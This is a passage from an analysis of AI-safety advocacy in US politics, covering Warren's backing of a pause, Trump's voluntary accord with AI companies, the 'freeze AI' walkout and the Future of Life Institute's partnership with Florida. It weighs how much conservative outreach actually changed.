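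Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The assembly may not have prompted her support, despite the timing. Coxon's warning was still in the news that week, the heads of the leading AI companies had just called for a slowdown themselves, and Warren has fought large technology companies for years. Her support may strengthen the cause among Democrats, but it is not evidence that the assembly reached anyone on the right.

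Two weeks after the assembly, Trump reached an accord with six AI companies. It was the sort of executive action Bannon had asked for, but its commitments were voluntary. According to the Center for AI Safety, the accord also said that turning them into law might make sense "over time". Trump had just called the danger a hoax, so this was a noticeable change of tone. The companies' own warnings, the summer's break-ins and the approaching election could each explain the change at least as well as the assembly's one day of speeches.

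The assembly also launched a campaign to "freeze AI", with a national walkout planned for 20 October. Irreplaceable organised it. Climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights organisations had founded the group that summer. On the day, activists rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

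Hardly anyone from the Bannon end of the coalition seems to have helped with Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Its 18 listed partners include the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, National Nurses United and Schools Drop ICE, which campaigns against immigration enforcement. A few are AI safety groups, but none is recognisably conservative. Meanwhile, Kremer's side of Humans First was running a 35-stop bus tour against data centers. Left and right had shared a stage in September, but afterwards they went back to organising their own supporters.

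The assembly's other project, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, is still untested. The alliance of more than 50 organisations plans to work on state laws when legislatures meet in January 2027. States are a sensible place to start because the Senate has already refused once to stop them from regulating AI.

### What outreach probably changed

Most of the prominent conservatives on the institute's platform didn't need persuading. Beck published his warning about automation in 2023, and Allen was covering AI for Bannon's programme well before the New Orleans meeting. Many Republican voters had also been worried about AI for years. The institute therefore succeeded in finding conservative signatories partly because conservatives were already concerned about AI.

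It is easier to credit the institute with bringing these people together. Progressives like Bracy and the religious leaders she met had been working on the same subject without knowing one another, and there is little reason to think they would have met without an invitation. Allen was surprised by the range of people in New Orleans and by how quickly they agreed on safety. These contacts could help legislators who need support from both parties, but nobody has yet traced a law to them.

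The clearest example of cooperation with a Republican government is in Florida. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. DeSantis was already a critic of the industry and might have found another partner if the institute hadn't been there. The partnership deals with chatbots that harm children and other vulnerable people, a subject the parties already agreed on, and does not directly address AI that escapes human control.
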